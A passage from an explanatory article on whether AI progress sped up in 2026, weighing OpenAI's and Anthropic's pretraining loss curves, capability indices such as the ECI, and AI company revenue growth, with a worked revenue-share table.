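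Suppose the prediction loss of a company's best model would normally fall by 0.03 a year, from 0.90 to 0.81 in three years. If large training runs fail for the first two years and succeed in the third, the loss stays at 0.90 for two years and then falls to 0.81 in one. Progress in the third year looks three times as fast as normal, and its ratio to progress in the earlier years is undefined because the loss didn't fall in them. But the company ends up with the same loss it would have had without the failures.

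This explanation accounts for both the flat stretch and the steep one more easily than more code in the training data does. It also implies that OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly than in 2026 once the company has used up the backlog. Pachocki, however, thinks a similar avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

Better data is another possible cause. Patel and Han combined each year's publicly known training methods with each year's public text collections, from 2019 to 2025. At their largest scale, better data cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better models and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Multiplied together, these gains amount to a roughly 44-fold increase in efficiency over six years, or a little less than a doubling every year.

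They used benchmark questions, so these gains aren't just a closer match between training text and test text. But their models were tiny by 2026 standards, and they suspect that data quality matters less for large models, which have more capacity to learn from worse text. They also think that efficiency understates what better models contributed, because many innovations made it possible to train at a much larger scale. Their results make better data a plausible part of OpenAI's improvement, but don't explain why it would have arrived suddenly in February 2026.

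The effects of better methods are also hard to separate from those of larger training runs, because many methods help more as runs grow (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). In Davidson's made-up example, a mixture-of-experts design saves only about 10% of the computing power in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A company might invent such a method while its runs are small and see most of the benefit only when it scales up. The improvement would then look like the result of a sudden burst of research, or of spending alone, even though it required both the earlier method and the larger run.

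Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of release dates. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the earlier ones, larger runs are enough to explain the bend. If their losses are lower than the old curve predicts for their compute, then better data, better methods or a more favorable test set must have contributed. To tell whether a gain came from a new method or from an old one that works better at scale, OpenAI would also have to estimate what its 2023 methods would achieve in a 2026-sized run. Cotra and colleagues also say that more data would help interpret the acceleration. Without that data, gw's catch-up story seems the best single explanation of the curve's shape, though AI could still have helped find some of the improvements.

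### Anthropic's curve and what loss leaves out

Anthropic's loss curve offers a partial test of the catch-up explanation, which applies only to OpenAI. METR updated its analysis after Kaplan published Anthropic's losses on 4 December. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, and that METR thinks part of the difference may come from OpenAI's flat stretch. Anthropic's loss kept falling through those years.

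Only the shapes of the two loss curves can be compared, because the companies use different test texts. A loss of 0.8 might be excellent on one text and poor on the other, and even a fall of 0.1 could be harder to achieve on one of them. The shapes fit gw's account fairly well, since Anthropic, which had no long stall, has the weaker bend. But OpenAI's past failures can't explain why Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster.

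Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but lists three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One is that loss misses much of what makes models capable, because large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved scores on measures such as the ECI but hardly changed the loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, summarises two further problems. A limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could use the wait to find better ways to train.

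Pretraining loss can fail to reflect large gains in capability, as it did with OpenAI's o1 and later o3. According to Lorica, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Epoch AI's public index had the first GPT-4o at 128 and o3 at 147, so the gap doesn't depend on one company's version of the index. Someone tracking only loss would have seen almost no progress in the 11 months between the two releases.

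Ivanov estimated more generally how much progress isn't reflected in loss, by predicting the 19 models' ECI scores from their loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (between 35% and 75%) didn't come from lower loss. Ivanov isn't sure that this applies to the leading companies' models, and the share was probably much higher for OpenAI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

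### Why the bends have different dates

Epoch AI estimates that the ECI's trend steepened in April 2024, which was in the middle of the period when OpenAI's loss was flat. Techkoll reports that OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly around February 2026, but that neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a corresponding bend then. Anthropic's ECI scores did bend in late 2025, as nostalgebraist found, but OpenAI's loss can't explain them.

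The loss data therefore neither confirm the 2024 speed-up nor count against it. The loss stayed flat, as it should have if either reinforcement learning or a change in the benchmarks caused the speed-up. The data do make it unlikely that better pretraining caused the 2024 speed-up in OpenAI's models.

The missing bend in 2026 is more puzzling, because better base models should usually make better finished models. On 5 December three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested that the bend is missing because models also differ in how much they gain from writing more text before they answer. Loss doesn't capture this gain, whereas models can write at length in the tests behind the ECI and METR's index. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in one of these two ways, base model quality or the gain from writing more, for a few years and then in the other.

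For example, suppose that before 2026 better pretraining added 1 point a year to OpenAI's scores and better use of written reasoning added 13. If each then adds 7 points a year, pretraining's contribution has grown sevenfold but the total is still 14. The loss curve would bend sharply while the index kept rising in a straight line. This could help explain why the slowdown that some forecasters expected in 2026 didn't arrive, since pretraining would have taken over as the easy gains from reinforcement learning ran out. The idea is still a hypothesis, and METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its reports.

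A less interesting possibility is that OpenAI's newer training data simply resemble its test code more closely, which would bend the trend in loss but not in the indices. A sevenfold change in the slope of the loss also doesn't mean a sevenfold change in the growth of capability, because nobody knows how much capability a 0.01 fall in loss corresponds to. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

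### Revenue

Todd calls revenue a favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. Companies are unlikely to keep paying for AI that doesn't help them, especially when cheaper open models are available. Todd's figures, which exclude Google's Gemini, show the leading AI companies' total revenue growing 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

Growth in the companies' total revenue can speed up even if no single company's growth does. This would happen if Company A's revenue always grew 3.5-fold a year and Company B's always grew tenfold. These rates are similar to those of OpenAI, whose revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year, and Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing about tenfold.

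| Year | Company A | Company B | Total | B's share | Growth of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 100 | 5% | |
| 1 | 333 | 50 | 383 | 13% | 3.8 times |
| 2 | 1,164 | 500 | 1,664 | 30% | 4.3 times |
| 3 | 4,073 | 5,000 | 9,073 | 55% | 5.5 times |
| 4 | 14,256 | 50,000 | 64,256 | 78% | 7.1 times |

The total's growth nearly doubles, from 3.8 times to 7.1 times, only because Company B makes up a larger share of the total. That growth can never exceed ten times. If A stopped losing customers to B, or if B had been growing mainly by taking A's customers, B's growth would slow once it had most of the market.

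This effect doesn't fully explain early 2026, however. With these growth rates, the total grows by a factor of 3.5 + 6.5s in a year, where s is B's share at the start. Eightfold growth would require s to be about 69%. Anthropic had only just caught up with OpenAI by the spring, so it must have started the year with less than half of the two companies' revenue, which caps the growth at 6.75-fold. The rest came from an actual burst at Anthropic, whose revenue tripled in the first three months, an annual rate of 81-fold. Todd thought this couldn't last because there isn't enough computing power to serve so many new customers.

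A burst in revenue is also weak evidence of a burst in capability. Customers may start paying when a model becomes reliable enough for their work, even if it has improved no faster than its predecessors, and a company can grow quickly by selling a good product it already had. Todd cites the price of renting AI chips as another sign of demand. The price had been falling by about 30% a year and then rose by 30% in four months, but Todd wasn't sure whether this was a lasting trend or a temporary rise caused by Anthropic's popular Claude Code and Cowork products. Todd thinks the better test is whether Anthropic keeps growing about tenfold a year once it earns most of the industry's revenue, because it could no longer grow that fast mainly by taking market share.
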